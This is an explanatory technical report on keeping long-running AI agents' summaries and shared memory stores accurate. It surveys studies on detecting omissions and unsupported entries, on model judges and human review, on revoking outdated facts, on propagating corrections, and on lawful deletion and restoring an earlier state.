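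Averaging those verdicts loses much of the benefit, because one missing fact in about 38 barely changes the average. The complete notes contained 95.3% of their listed facts on average, and the notes with an omission contained 92.9%. Flagging a note whenever a critical fact was absent caught 2.7 times as many omissions as using the average did, with the same share of false alarms.

Even so, this rule found only 24.6% of the omissions in the full set, with false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. It found none of the 57 omissions where the fact was missing from its proper place but restated elsewhere in the note. Another method used a single prompt that told the model to list the facts and check each one. With enough room to reason, the model found 36.9% of the omissions, with false alarms on 6.2% of complete notes.

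The fact-by-fact method was also poor at detecting additions and alterations. It ranked 66% of those pairs correctly, compared with 94% for the best ordinary judge, because an invented sentence doesn't remove any fact from the list. A developer who relies on model judges therefore needs one check for omissions and another for additions and alterations.

Omissions matter at least as much in agents' summaries as in clinical notes. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) attributes roughly 90% of the compaction failures in its coding and web-research tests to omissions.

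### How many items to check

A reviewer can usually check every claim in one summary. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026), 667 summaries contained 26,881 entries, or about 40 each. A record or a large shared store contains far more, so the reviewer has to sample it.

Suppose 5% of the items are wrong. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen items are all correct is $0.95^n$. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one error, the reviewer needs

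$$1 - 0.95^n \ge 0.95, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4,$$

or 59 items. Finding no errors among 59 items is good evidence that the error rate is below 5%, but it doesn't show that the store is free of errors. If 1% of the items were wrong, a sample of 59 would still contain no errors 55% of the time, and the reviewer would need 299 items for a 95% chance of finding one.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. A reviewer who misses half of them needs 119 items instead of 59. To detect omissions, the reviewer has to sample facts from the record rather than claims from the summaries.

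Each time reviewers check a summary, they need to look specifically for every constraint whose loss would be serious, because a random sample will probably miss a rare one. Suppose the record of the billing work contains 2,000 facts and instructions, one of which is "Never call the production database directly." A random sample of 59 has a 3% chance of including it. If it were the only item missing from the summary, the omission rate would be only 0.05%, even though the omission is serious. Random sampling is still useful for estimating how common errors are among the other items.

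### Removing entries that have no source

Source-Judged Compaction, a method Min and Chen published in October 2026, automates the search for support. It addresses a problem that starts with compaction prompts, the instructions for writing summaries. Of 29 such prompts that Min and Chen collected from widely used agent systems, 21 ask for decisions or next steps. The resulting summary mixes what happened with the summarising model's suggestions for what to do next, and the agent can't tell the two apart afterwards.

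Min and Chen measured how much of a summary has no source by using OpenClaw's prompt on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. They checked the summary entries with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Jev found no source for 17.9% of entries. The share was 3.4% for exact identifiers, 67.7% for open tasks and 86.1% for the user's pending requests. These figures are upper limits because Jev tends to reject entries that do have a source.

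Some of the unsupported entries led to failed runs. Min and Chen examined 35 failed runs, and in 29 of them the action that caused the failure carried out an entry in the summary. Of those 29 entries, 22 had no support in any tool output, and three more contradicted tool outputs. In one task, the user wanted to send a friend the movie titles that the friend had asked for. The summary recorded this as sending "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title it had found. The proportions are rough because language models traced the failures and nine of the 35 came from variants of a single task.

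Source-Judged Compaction adds a step after the usual summary. The software splits the summary into entries and searches the tool outputs for passages relevant to each one. It sends the entries and passages to Jev in a single request, and Jev estimates the probability that each entry contains information from a tool output or the previous summary. The software deletes entries that score below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. It repeats this at every compaction, because the summarising model keeps producing new unsupported entries, about four decisions or tasks per summary.

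The table gives the share of tasks that agents solved in all three of their attempts. OfficeBench is a test of office work with documents, spreadsheets and email.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | Ordinary summary | After removing entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
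| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

The gain on AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Luna was substantial, at 15 of 168 tasks. The smallest gain was two of 95 tasks, and in that setting the average success rate fell by a percentage point. Jev cost less than $0.002 per task. Min and Chen set compaction to start at only about 4,000 tokens on AppWorld and 2,000 on OfficeBench so that it would happen within each task. The results may therefore differ for agents that compact much longer histories.

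The method can only delete, so it can't restore anything that the summary left out. It checks whether an entry has a source, not whether the entry is true. In a sample of 300 decisions and tasks, 92.2% of the supported entries were correct, but so were 90.6% of the unsupported ones. An entry that draws a wrong conclusion from a real test result will pass. Because the previous summary counts as a source, an invented entry that gets past Jev once will have a source in later checks.

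Some of what the method deletes is useful. Jev classified only 64.2% of the supported entries in the sample as supported. In one task, the method removed a note that restricted a text message to newly registered recipients, and MiniMax-M3 then failed in two of three attempts.

A developer would also have to change the method before using it in long conversations. It doesn't count the user's request as a source, which is safe in these benchmarks because the request stays in the agent's context. But in a long conversation, compaction can replace the user's messages, as it did with Summer Yue's instruction not to delete emails. The method as tested could delete such an instruction from the summary even if the summariser had kept it. Min and Chen acknowledge that the method would then have to count earlier user messages as sources, which they have not tested.

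### Comparing the summary with the agent's next steps

Slipstream, published in May 2026, tests whether a summary supports the agent's decisions. Normally an agent waits for its summary and then continues from it, so nobody sees what it would have done with the full history. Slipstream lets the agent keep working from the full history while another process writes the summary. In that time, the agent takes an average of 2.1 more steps in BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, or 3.7 in SWE-bench Verified. Because the summary has not influenced those steps, they show what the agent needed.

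A judge then compares the summary with the new steps. It gives one score out of ten for whether the summary supports the same plan and another for whether it contains the facts that the steps relied on. If the two scores average at least seven, the agent continues from the summary and the new steps. Otherwise the judge describes the problem, and the software has the summary repaired before the agent uses it.

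For example, one coding task was to remove the calls to a function from one file but keep them in another. The summary turned this into removing the function everywhere. An agent with the full history would leave the second file alone and start testing, so its next steps would conflict with the summary.

Compared with ordinary compaction, Slipstream raised accuracy by 2.6–8.8 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 1.3–4.6 points on BrowseComp. It also cut total time by 11–40%, because the agent no longer waited for summaries. Writing the summary in the background without judging it saved time but barely changed accuracy, so the accuracy gain came from the judging. Most of that gain remained when the judge had only two or three billion parameters. The agents ran on models with 9 and 36 billion parameters, and Chen, Pan and colleagues did not test the leading models.

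Slipstream can catch only the errors that matter within the next few steps. On SWE-bench Verified, 88% of the errors that changed the agent's behaviour first did so within three steps, and the rest did so too late for Slipstream to catch. That figure excludes errors whose effects never appeared during the task. A constraint that becomes relevant a week later would almost certainly go unchecked.

The judge sees the summary and the new steps but not the record. If the agent has misread a test result, the summary and the new steps may both repeat the mistake, and the judge will find them consistent.

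The scoring rule is also more lenient than it looks. A summary that scores ten for the plan and four for the information averages seven and passes, even though the judge's instructions describe a four as missing some key information. A developer could fix this by requiring a minimum for each score.

### Finding the stage that failed

When an agent uses a shared store and gives a wrong answer, you can't tell from the answer alone where the error began. If a test changes the batch limit but an agent still uses the old one, the new result may never have reached the store, it may have reached the store without replacing the old entry, or the agent may have misread a correct entry. Rewriting the agent's instructions would help only in the last case.

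Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, built a benchmark that scores these stages separately. It consists of simulated conversations between 20 users and an assistant, with about 15,000 marked facts that a memory system should save or update. After each conversation, the benchmark compares the new entries with the marked facts, checks whether old entries have changed as they should, and asks questions about the user. These are the results for the shorter version of the conversations:

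| Memory system | Facts extracted | Updates made correctly | Updates missed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% |
| Zep | Not measured | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% |

Most of the problems began at extraction, because a system can't update a fact that it never saved. The separate scores also show a problem that isn't visible in the overall figures. Memobase made a wrong change in only 0.55% of the required updates, but it attempted just 5.75% of them, so nearly one in ten of its attempts was wrong.

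Newer systems do much better. *MemReader* (2026) reports a model that extracted 96.6% of the facts and made 94.6% of the updates correctly on the same benchmark.

HaluMem doesn't score the search of the store separately, so if the store contains the right entry but the search doesn't return it, the benchmark counts this as a failure to answer. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, their survey of how agents' conclusions depend on evidence, and found that none tests the whole chain.

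A developer can still trace individual failures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case in which compaction dropped an observation and the agent then recommended removing code that was still needed. The reviewer identified the missing observation as the cause, changed one compaction rule and rebuilt the shortened history from the same raw record. Because the record is the same, the reviewer can see what the new rule changes.

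### How far to trust a model judge

Most of these checks use a language model or a model like Jev as the judge, so the judge's errors matter. In Min and Chen's tests, Jev scored a supported entry above an unsupported one 90.5% of the time, compared with 79.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Both were worse at telling correct entries from incorrect ones, at 73.3% for Jev and 63.9% for Luna. When the model that wrote the summary also judged it, agents did worse than with no check in three of the four settings.

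Adding another judge helps less than one might expect, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared Jev with three language models on essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated. Wherever the ratings used a graded scale, the judges agreed with one another more than with the people. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The judges' errors may overlap less on summaries, because tracing a claim to a test log is a different task from rating an essay.

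Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim. If they accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose two judges each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 1% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers, both would accept 3.25%, more than three times as many.

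Developers often try to avoid shared errors by using judges from different model families. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models, using classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing accurate judges is likely to help more than choosing unrelated ones. Better models may still make the same mistakes, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

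To expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers, the developer can ask each judge about a claim and its opposite in separate requests, such as "A ran the test before the upgrade" and "A ran the test after the upgrade". A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one. For written answers, this exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks exactly like a correct verdict.

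A judge that sees only the summary has to rely on general knowledge, which can work well for public subjects. Fox and colleagues tested a judge on medical texts without any source document, and it ranked the text with an error below the corrected version in 83% of pairs. But a judge has no such knowledge of a private billing system. It couldn't tell from the sentence "Batches above 50 time out" that the real number was 500, so it needs the relevant passages of the record.

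### When a person should review a summary

A person should review a summary before an agent uses it for something high-stakes or irreversible, such as deleting customer data. A person should also review it when a vital constraint is missing or has been reworded, when the record and the summary lead to different decisions, or when a judge is unsure. These rules won't catch errors that the judges share, because nothing flags them, so the person should also review a random sample of the summaries that every judge has passed.

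The rates from Fox and colleagues' benchmark give an idea of how much work a reviewer could have. If 100 of 1,000 summaries lack an important fact, and a judge flags 24.6% of these and 2.7% of the others, the reviewer receives about 49 summaries. About 25 of them have a real omission, and the judge misses the other 75 summaries with omissions. On notes from commercial products, the same method flagged 51.7% of the notes with a known omission, but also 22.4% of those in which an earlier review had found no problem. At those rates, the reviewer would receive about 250 summaries, of which only about 50 would have a known omission. A developer has to measure how often a judge wrongly flags the group's own summaries before deciding how many people the review needs.

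Human reviewers also miss errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians who reviewed drafted messages without the source documents caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether or not the errors were omissions. Other published detection rates are as high as 92%, depending on the task and whether the reviewer had the source.

The reviewer needs a specific point to check and the evidence for it. With only a low score, the reviewer has to read everything again. A more useful flag would be "The summary does not mention library version 3.2", shown with the line from Tuesday's test log, the text around it and the matching part of the summary. If the flag concerns a constraint the user set, the reviewer needs the user's original words.

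The reviewer also needs to know which decision depends on the missing fact. A physician quickly graded ten facts that Fox and colleagues' method had rated critical. Without seeing the method's grades, the physician agreed about only one, but after reconsidering the facts with those grades and more of the context, agreed about six. The physician co-wrote the study and the sample is tiny, but the same could easily happen with the refund problem, where a missing version number looks trivial until the reviewer learns that agent B is about to delay customers' refunds because of it.

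The software should hide the judge's verdict until the person has reached one. Otherwise the person may simply agree with the judge, and the review will add little to the automatic check.

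## Correcting and maintaining the record over a long deployment

An entry in the record can be true when an agent writes it and become false later. For example, the limit of 500 refunds per batch is no longer needed once version 3.3 of the payment library has fixed the timeouts behind it. Comparing a summary with the record can't reveal this kind of error. Over several months, many entries become outdated this way, and somebody has to notice each change, correct the entry, and then correct whatever other agents built on it.

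### Four ways to treat an outdated entry

Suppose agent C tests large batches on version 3.3 and none of them times out. The store can treat the old limit in four ways:

| Choice | What happens to the old entry | What a later agent finds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append | It stays as it was, beside C's result | Either version or both | The old version may come up first |
| Overwrite | C's result replaces it | Only the new version | A mistaken update destroys a correct entry |
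| Mark as superseded | It stays, with a label and a link to C's result | Both, with the old one labelled | The search or the agent may ignore the label |
| Revoke | It moves to an archive outside ordinary search | Only the new version | The software must recognise that the two entries conflict |

Appending a new fact leaves the old one in the store, and search is poor at picking the newer of the two. *StaleBench* (2026) gives the example of a store with two statements about the cyclist Peter Sagan, one naming an old team and one naming a new one. A question about Sagan's current team matches both about equally well. Across the real facts in the benchmark, similarity search returned the outdated version 53% of the time.

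A label helps only if the software uses it. *StaleBench* also tested Graphiti, a memory system that labels old facts as invalid when new ones arrive, and found that its default search ignores the labels.

Overwriting avoids both problems but discards the history. If the shop goes back to version 3.2 because of another bug, the group will need the old limit again, and an archive would still have it. The evidence on false entries supports keeping conflicting entries side by side while nobody knows which is right. Once an agent has established that the world has changed, the old entry should no longer appear in ordinary searches.

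### When an old memory is worse than none

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, measured what happens if it stays. In each run, a simulated agent worked through 160 tasks in four phases of 40, choosing a tool for each task and learning whether it worked. The right tool stayed mostly the same at first, then changed without warning, and later changed back. These are the success rates in the phase after the reversal, averaged over 50 runs:

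| Memory | Success after the reversal |
|---|---|
| None | 30.9% |
| Append-only | 21.0% |
| Overwrite with the latest success | 21.0% |
| Clear the memory after detecting failure | 79.6% |
| Revoke contradicted entries (TEPA) | 95.0% |

Agents with append-only memory did worse than agents with no memory because they kept returning to a tool that had stopped working. The same happened when the tasks involved real files and programs.

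Overwriting failed because the agents learned about the change through failures, and the method stored only successes. The old entry therefore stayed until the agent happened to succeed with another tool. In a separate test where new facts arrived as plain statements, overwriting and revoking both scored 89.0%, compared with 58.3% for appending. A group that discovers changes through failures therefore has to count those failures against the entry that led to them.

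TEPA does this by counting the observations that support an entry, $s$, and those that contradict it, $f$. It estimates the chance that the entry still holds as

$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

and revokes the entry if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. That rule alone would be slow for well-established entries. An entry with 20 confirmations would need 49 contradictions before $q$ fell below 0.3. TEPA therefore also revokes an entry when its recent success rate drops below 34%, based on at least three outcomes. Its remaining errors, about two in 40 tasks, came mostly just after the reversal.

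The exact scores are weak evidence about real agents, because in these tests a fixed program, not a language model, chose the tools. Revoking also depends on a *key*, a label for what each entry is about, which the software uses to tell when two entries conflict. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of the keys, success fell from 95.0% to 77.7%. On the longest histories they tried, TEPA answered no questions correctly, while appending got 35.0% right. In a test on users' changing preferences, TEPA did no better overall than having no memory.

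*Fortunate Recall* (2026) suggests that old entries harm language models too. Its systems passed 75.8% of tests when the search returned no harmful outdated entries, and 6.0% when it did. If a share $\pi$ of searches returns such entries, the overall pass rate is

$$0.758\,(1-\pi) + 0.060\,\pi.$$

Two of the systems compared had $\pi$ values of 27% and 8%. Reducing $\pi$ from the first value to the second should then raise the pass rate by 13 percentage points, and the measured difference was 12. Part of the drop to 6% may occur because questions that attract outdated entries are harder anyway, but the close prediction suggests that the entries cause much of it.

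### Noticing that something has changed

C's test directly contradicts the old limit, but contradictions are often implicit. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't refer to cycling, but the assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes.

Their benchmark contains 400 such cases, hidden in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, both messages concern the same fact, such as where the user lives. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines another, as with the broken leg. Each case comes with three questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% correctly overall:

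| Question | Same fact | Knock-on effect |
|---|---|---|
| Does the old fact still hold? | 92% | 69% |
| A request that wrongly assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% |
| An ordinary request that depends on the new fact | 71% | 55% |

The model usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but went along with requests that assumed the fact was still true. This matters in a group because agents' requests to one another contain many assumptions. For example, "Split the 12,000 refunds into batches of 500" assumes that the 500-refund limit still applies.

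A memory system can also retrieve new evidence and still answer wrongly. LightMem was the best of the existing memory systems that Chao and colleagues tested. When asked directly about an old fact, it retrieved the new evidence in 77.5% of cases, but answered 56.1% of those wrongly. The old memory was often available when LightMem stored new evidence, but it marked only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update.

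Chao and colleagues then built CUPMEM. When new information arrives, a model checks each old memory that the information might affect and keeps it, marks it as stale, replaces it, or marks the matter as unresolved. With the older model GPT-4o-mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from the first two kinds of question. On ordinary requests, CUPMEM scored only 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro.

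Newer models will probably score higher, though size alone may not help. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) reports an effect on models' reliance on stale memory that reverses as the models get larger. Some of the benchmark's cases require a bold inference. In one, a user who lived in Portland finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the correct answer is that the user no longer lives there. A cautious agent might reasonably suspect that the user is on holiday, and an agent that revised its memory on every such hint would lose true entries.

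The billing group can avoid much of this guesswork by giving every entry a field for the software version it applies to. After the message "Library upgraded to 3.3", a program can then list the entries marked 3.2 and request new tests, even though the message doesn't mention refunds.

### Correcting every copy

By the time C corrects the limit, the old figure may be in a daily summary, a plan, agent B's notes and a script that splits refund jobs. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of such derived material stays in use after its source changes. Six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items available to agents, and 92.4% to 99.7% of later actions still used invalidated information.

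The proposed remedy uses stored links between each item and the items it came from. When a source changes, the software follows these links and withdraws every item derived from that source before repairing any of them. It then rebuilds what it can from sources that are still valid, tests the results, and restores an item only if it and everything it depends on have passed.

With complete links, no outdated item stays available. This follows from the design and is not an experimental finding. Zhao and colleagues did measure what happens when links are missing, and the damage is much larger than the gap in the links. A simple model explains why. If an item hangs at the end of a chain of $L$ links, and each link is missing with probability $p$, the correction fails to reach the item with probability

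$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

A chain of 19 links fits their results well:

| Links missing | Outdated items still available, measured | Predicted for a chain of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 31.9% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 62.3% |

Real networks of items are more complicated than a single chain, but the fit suggests linking every summary and entry directly to the raw log. Each chain then has only one link, so losing 1% of links leaves about 1% of items uncorrected. Writing each summary from the record creates these short chains without extra effort and also preserves more of what the agents learned.

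After withdrawing items because of corrections, the system could restore only 45.1% of the repairable ones on one benchmark and 33.1% on the other. After deletions, the figures were 22.4% and 5.1%. The group has to work without the rest until somebody rebuilds them.

Labels can reduce this problem. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, mark a replaced entry as superseded and a claim that relied on it as needing verification. If a decision used that claim, they mark the decision as history only. Agents can still consult B's old plan to explain why some refunds went out late. On 300 test questions, passing the labels along the links between entries reduced wrong answers from 11 to 3, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers supplied the links by hand, so the test didn't show whether software could find them.

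Software that has to guess which entries a change affects can easily withdraw too many. *TRACE* (2026), a system for groups of agents, first makes a broad list of possible conflicts, then checks each against the original observations. For example, a confirmed change of destination invalidates a hotel recommendation for the old destination, but a conversation about trains doesn't invalidate an itinerary. The newer statement must also pass its own checks before agents may rely on it.

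The links can be simple. *MemShift* (2026) reduces them to three items: how many events each source contained when an agent derived the entry, which version of the definition it used, and who wrote it. If a test log contained 20 runs when A summarised it and now contains 40, the software can detect that the summary is out of date without reading either. *PLACEMEM* (2026) extends these links to search indexes and saved computations, which are also copies, although nobody reads them as text.

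### When a store recovers from its own errors

Agents may also correct a store by adding better entries. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, tested when this works. Their store started with ten entries about one made-up company, and in the main test nine of them gave a false figure. At each of 150 steps, the software picked eight entries at random, a model answered a plain question from them, and the answer became a new entry, with no old entries removed.

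Nearly all the stores ended up either mostly true or mostly false. Of 220 runs with five models, 39 ended with at most 31% false entries, 173 with at least 51%, and eight in between. Chance played a large part. In each of two runs of the same model, seven of the first eight entries the model read were false. It answered correctly anyway in one run, and the store ended 7% false, but in the other it copied the false figure, and the store ended 99% false.

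Adding a few entries known to be true helped most at the start. With nine false entries out of ten, 15 true ones reduce the false share to

$$\frac{9}{10+15} = 36\%.$$

If the store has already grown to 145 entries, 144 of them false, adding the same 15 true entries reduces the false share only to $144/160 = 90\%$. In the experiment, the false figure took over in 20% of runs when the true entries came first, 33% when they were spread out, 40% when they came last, and 47% when there were none. Each rate comes from 15 runs, but the schedules ranked the same way in a larger test with 220 runs per schedule.

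Accepting only answers that agreed with the majority of the store made matters worse because most entries were already false, and every model's store ended about 99% false. Labels showing where an entry came from helped only when they were related to whether it was true. Searching the store by similarity instead of picking entries at random kept a mostly true store true, but it also ensured that a mostly false store stayed false.

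Models repeated false entries less often when they knew the subject well. When they saw only false entries about real capital cities, they repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the cities they knew least and 41% for those they knew best. No model knows a private shop's batch limit from training, so a billing store is closer to the case of the least-known cities. But Chen and colleagues' agents could not check anything, whereas billing agents can run a test, so the rates may not carry over to billing, though the case for checking early probably does.

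Every one of these stores still contained the true entry. When at least half of a store was false, a model that made eight separate searches was 38 percentage points more likely to turn up the right answer at least once than with a single search. False entries in an append-only store make the true one harder to find but don't delete it, which is a good reason to keep the raw log even when the working store has gone wrong.

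### A day of work on memory

AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) describes how the agents of the AI Village spent 25 May 2026 improving their own memories. The model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the narrative, which carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies.

Many agents chose the same design, a short core file that they read every session and that points to a larger archive outside their memory. Two cut their core files to 500 and 823 words. The narrative calls these reductions of 93% and 95%, although it may be comparing characters with words. The instructions had suggested external storage and the agents could read one another's messages, so the narrative overstates their agreement by describing it as independent.

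Claude Opus 4.7 sent the same feedback to a colleague twice, although its memory contained a rule to check for earlier messages first. The agent had the rule but didn't act on it, which is a different failure from losing a rule in compaction. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves" and that it should turn them into steps at fixed points in its work. GPT-5.5 then wrote a script that blocks a duplicate message until the agent has filled in a four-part note.

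Opus 4.7 divided its principles into seven rules to read every session and a file of past mistakes to consult when needed. It also wrote tests to check whether it could find particular items in its archive, and the tests caught real defects. Another agent built a shared index of more than 118 items across ten archives.

Nobody measured whether the agents worked better afterwards. AI Digest observes that the agents spent much of their effort building memory systems instead of using them.

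*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town where software does more of this work. The software keeps a timestamped record of events, actions and conversations, which each agent can search. Each agent also keeps a diary of its own summaries, and a third store holds its history with every other agent, including alliances and levels of trust. Unlike a Village agent, whose memory contains only what it chose to write down, an agent in the town can compare its diary with a record it didn't write. The software also enforces some rules, so an agent that isn't at the town hall can't vote, even if it believes it is there.

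Five towns ran for 15 days with the same roles and rules, four with a single model each and the fifth with a mix of them. The results ranged from stable self-government to the loss of the whole population, and the towns had visibly diverged within a week. Models also behaved differently in the mixed town than in the single-model towns. All five towns had the same three memory systems, so good memory design doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The study can't show whether the design helped, because no town ran without it.

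### A plan for twelve agents over 90 days

Suppose the billing group has twelve agents, each producing 2 million tokens of history a day, about what a busy coding agent produces in eight hours. After 90 days the record contains

$$12 \times 90 \times 2{,}000{,}000 = 2.16 \text{ billion tokens.}$$

At four bytes a token, that is about 8.6 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. It would fill 5.4 million printed pages, or a million-token context window 2,160 times. Reading it once would cost $10,800 at $5 per million tokens, ten times the cached price used earlier. Rereading the whole record so far every evening for 90 days would take 98 billion tokens and cost about $490,000.

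The group should therefore keep the whole record and read selected parts of it. If a model rebuilds each agent's summary every evening from 200,000 tokens of relevant passages, it reads 216 million tokens over the 90 days, which costs $1,080.

The working store will also become too long to read in one pass. If each agent writes 20 entries a day at 95 tokens each, the store reaches 21,600 entries, or just over 2 million tokens. This takes up only about 8 megabytes, so saving a full copy every night needs less than a gigabyte in total.

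A plan for the 90 days could look like this:

| Part | What to do | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Software saves every message, action and tool result, with the agent, time, task and software version. Agents can search the log but not edit it. | Infrastructure engineer | Practice, supported by tests in which agents did better with access to the record |
| Constraints | A separate file holds users' rules word for word, and the software loads it into every context. The software itself blocks the most dangerous actions. | Product manager | Measured for keeping rules in context. Blocking rests on practice. |
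| Entries | Each has a subject, conditions, a status and a direct link to the log. Revoked entries go to an archive. | The engineer for that part of the system | Measured, but mostly in artificial tests |
| Summaries | A model rebuilds them every evening from passages in the log, not from yesterday's summary. | The same engineer | Measured in small worlds where the writer could read the whole record. Nobody has tested selected passages at this scale. |
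| Checks | Software and a model check every entry in the first week, then a random 59 a week. Any upgrade triggers new tests of the entries that depend on it. | Reviewer | Early checking measured in one simulation. The timetable is a judgement. |
| Corrections | Software withdraws everything derived from a changed entry, then rebuilds and tests it. | Reviewer | Measured with complete links |
| Restoring | Software saves a copy every night, and the team practises restoring one each month. | Infrastructure engineer | Practice alone |

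Nobody has tested the whole plan for 90 days, and no study here compares groups with and without named human owners. The case for owners is that an entry marked "needs verification" can stay that way indefinitely if no one has the job of verifying it.

How often agents check an entry should depend on how much harm it could do if it were outdated. If a fact changes at a random moment between weekly checks, agents rely on the old version for three and a half days on average. That may be acceptable for a batch size but not for a customer's bank details, which an agent should look up again each time it needs them.

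### What a search can miss

A summary built from selected passages can contain only what the search found. If a conclusion needs five passages and the search has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, it finds all five only $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of the time. When one is missing, the model writing the summary may not detect the gap, because the other four can look complete.

The search also finds only what somebody thought to look for. If the timeouts happen only in batches that mix two currencies, a search for "refund timeout" will find the failures, but the passages it returns may not mention currency. An empty result is weak evidence that something never happened, since another agent may have described it in different words.

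Fixed fields help answer questions the team expects to ask. If the software records every failed job with its size, version and currencies, an agent can list all the failures and compare them. To look for problems the team didn't anticipate, a model can read a small random sample of the log each week, although it will miss most rare ones. When a serious fault remains unexplained, the team should pay for a model to read the complete logs of the affected jobs.

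### Deleting information and restoring an earlier state

A complete record of refunds contains names, bank details and complaints, and the shop may not have the right to keep all of it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that some systems can't lawfully or safely save full histories, even though these would help find mistakes. It suggests removing sensitive fields, keeping logs for a shorter time, storing sensitive files separately under stricter rules, or not collecting some material.

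If the shop deletes raw logs after 30 days, then by day 60 nobody can check an entry from day 10 against its source or use that source to rebuild a summary. The software should therefore save the technical evidence, without the personal details, before the logs are deleted. For the refund timeouts, that means saving each run's batch size, currencies, library version and result, but not the customers' names.

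If a customer asks for deletion on day 60, the team has to remove the customer's information from derived records as well as the original message. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a sequence in which the software finds everything derived from the deleted material, invalidates it, removes saved copies, and rebuilds the rest from permitted sources. In the billing group, this has to include search indexes, nightly copies and the archive of revoked entries, which keeps their text. The team should test deletion separately from the agents' ordinary work, because an agent can complete a task correctly while using a fact that should have been deleted.

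Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that researchers study storing and retrieving information more than correcting or removing it. They call restoring an earlier state the rarest capability.

Suppose a false entry went into the store on day 37 and the team discovers it on day 52. Restoring the copy from day 36 would remove the error, but it would also lose 15 days of good work and bring back the old version of every fact that agents have since corrected, along with every detail that customers have since asked to have deleted. The software should first follow the links from the false entry and withdraw only that entry and what came from it. If the links are too incomplete for that, the team can load the old copy, reapply the later deletions and corrections, and then add the remaining entries after checking them.

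Neither method can undo what the agents did outside the store. The refunds they sent have arrived, and customers have read the emails. The restored store needs a list of those actions, or the agents may send the same refunds again.
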